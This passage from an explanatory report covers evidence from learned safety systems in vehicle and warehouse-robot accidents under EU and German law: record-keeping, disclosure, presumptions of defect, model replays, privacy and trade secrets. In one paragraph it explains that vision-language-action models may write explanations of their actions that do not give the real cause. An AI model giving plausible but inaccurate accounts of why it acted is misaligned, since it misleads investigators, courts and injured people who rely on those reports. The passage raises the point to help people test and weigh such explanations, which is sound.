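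In the taxi example, those images would show the worker but not the view of the cones at 11 seconds. The first version also does not cover the assistant's answer, since GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists remote assistance among the subjects that version does not address. The EU's approval rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022), do require fully automated vehicles to record requests to a remote operator and the operator's replies.

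The Regulation does not cover Level 2 cars like McGee's. Data from driver-assistance and driver-monitoring systems falls under separate rules for event data recorders, the "black boxes" that store a car's speed and braking around a crash. The next stage of those rules is due in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *EDR/DSSAD informal group status report to GRVA*.

How long the data must be kept and who may see it depend on further guidance and national law. In May 2026 the group was still planning its guidance on access. Industry bodies writing about heavy vehicles assumed the data would be stored for several months, and objected that sudden braking would trigger too many recordings. Germany's Road Traffic Act already has specific rules for Level 3 cars, which record when control passes between driver and system.

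The EU Machinery Regulation requires safety software with self-evolving behaviour to be able to record data on its safety-related decisions. The machine must also log later versions of its safety software and any interventions in it.

| Rule | Data | Kept for | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | Safety-related decisions of self-evolving systems | One year after collection | National authorities, on a reasoned request |
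| Machinery Regulation | Interventions and new versions of safety software | Five years after the upload | National authorities, on a reasoned request |
| German Road Traffic Act, Level 3 cars | Changes of control, requests to take over, faults | Six months, or three years after an accident | Traffic authorities, and people who need it for a legal claim |

If "self-evolving" excludes frozen models, the one-year record-keeping duty will not apply to most learned safety systems. Under the Machinery Regulation, the records also serve "exclusively" to demonstrate that the machine complies, so the regulation gives an injured worker no right to them and the worker has to ask a court.

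### Disclosure and presumptions in EU law

Under Article 9 of the EU Product Liability Directive, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order may cover only what is necessary and proportionate. The law firm Reed Smith notes that courts can also require the evidence in an "easily accessible and easily understandable" form, which would address the kind of document dump that a Florida state judge punished. A defendant can ask for evidence from the claimant too.

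Article 10 leaves the burden of proof with the claimant but makes courts presume certain things in set circumstances:

- The product is defective if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the harm in ordinary use.
- The defect caused the harm if the product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect.
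- Either or both apply if the claimant faces excessive difficulties of proof, especially because of technical complexity, and shows that the defect, the causal link or both are likely.

The maker can rebut all of these presumptions. Reed Smith lists machine learning among the factors courts should weigh when deciding whether proof is too difficult.

Suppose a robot sold in 2027 hits a warehouse worker kneeling to pick up a parcel and breaks her wrist. A learned model that checks camera images for people should have stopped the robot. Her losses are €60,000.

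1. She shows the court the warehouse's security video and a colleague's statement. The court orders the maker to disclose the robot's log, the model version and the test reports.
2. The log shows that the model gave the scene a score of 0.41 for "person", while the robot stops at 0.5. Her expert estimates that finding out why would take months and cost €150,000. The court accepts that proving a defect is excessively difficult.
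3. She still has to show that a defect is likely. The maker's test reports contain only 30 images of kneeling people out of 20,000, and two similar accidents have happened elsewhere.
4. The court presumes that the robot was defective and that the defect caused her injury.

The maker needs evidence about this scene, because its overall detection rate of 99.9% comes from tests in which nearly everyone was standing. It might show that the warehouse had stacked a box on the robot, against the instructions, and that the box hid part of the camera's view. If the same model version scores 0.93 once engineers remove the box from the images, and stops in 3,000 varied trials with kneeling people, the box becomes the likelier cause. The worker could answer that people predictably stack boxes on robots, so a safe robot should stop when something blocks its camera. That would be a different defect, which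 a judge can assess without studying the model's parameters.

The Directive's presumption of defect for failing to disclose evidence does not mention bad faith. Judge Bloom refused to treat Autopilot as defective partly because she found that Tesla had only been negligent in failing to disclose. Under the Directive, the same long failure might have triggered the presumption, though a judge might decide that the failure was cured because the file arrived before trial.

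A claimant in Europe could lose her case because the decision records were deleted before she sued. The Directive generally gives people three years to sue after they learn of the harm, the defect and who is responsible, but the Machinery Regulation requires decision records to be kept for only one year. Article 9 covers evidence that the defendant has, so a maker that lawfully deleted a log after 12 months may have nothing to disclose. The worker should therefore ask the maker and the warehouse to preserve the data as soon as she can.

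### What a replay can prove

In a replay, engineers run the same version of the model on the recorded sensor data. The augmented video in Benavides was simpler evidence, because it showed what the system had detected and planned but not why.

If the replay produces the commands in the log, this confirms that the records and the model version match. Engineers can then change one thing at a time. In the taxi case, they might erase a row of reflective cones beside the worker and find that the model now detects the worker at 38 metres instead of 15. That would be good evidence that the cones interfered with detection. Editing an image can leave traces that also affect the model, so the engineers should repeat the test with real cones on a track.

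A replay can fail if, for example, the model uses information from earlier moments that nobody saved. Like any test on a recorded drive, it also cannot show what would have happened if the altered model had braked at 38 metres. Only a closed-loop simulation can estimate whether the taxi would still have hit the worker. Even a perfect replay does not show which training examples produced the error, though the worker may not need to know that.

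Vision-language-action models can also produce a written explanation, such as "braking because the light is red". This text may not give the real cause, even if it seems to admit fault or excuse the system. The model may have learned to write what a person would say in that scene, while braking only because the car is already slowing, the shortcut described earlier. If engineers turn the light green in the replay and the car brakes exactly as before, the explanation was wrong about the cause. A court should therefore treat such text as a suggestion of what to test. The text should still be saved, because an explanation that mentions a worker is some evidence that the system detected a person.

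### Privacy and trade secrets

Crash records can expose people who had nothing to do with the crash. Street cameras film passers-by, cabin cameras film passengers, and location logs can show months of a driver's movements. Much of this exposure is avoidable, since investigators seldom need more than the minutes around the crash, and an expert can blur irrelevant faces. Deleting records of ordinary journeys quickly while keeping crash records for years, as Germany does for Level 3 cars, protects both privacy and evidence better than one retention period for everything.

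Competitors could copy model parameters and training data, so makers have a stronger case for protecting these than crash files. Article 9 requires courts to consider trade secrets and lets them order measures to keep disclosed material confidential. Trade secrecy is a reason to restrict who sees the material, but a weak reason to withhold a crash file altogether. Tesla says it has produced similar data in other lawsuits.

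A victim rarely needs the model's parameters, because an independent expert could run the frozen model on the maker's premises and choose the tests, so that the maker cannot select only flattering ones. The expert also has to know that the maker has supplied the original model and data. A checksum, a short code calculated from a file, can confirm this because altering the file almost certainly changes the code. According to Electrek, the victims' expert in Benavides found the snapshot's checksum and its server address in the car's memory. A machine could send such a code to a regulator straight after a crash. The code would reveal nothing about the driver or the model, but it would make a lost or altered file much harder to explain away.
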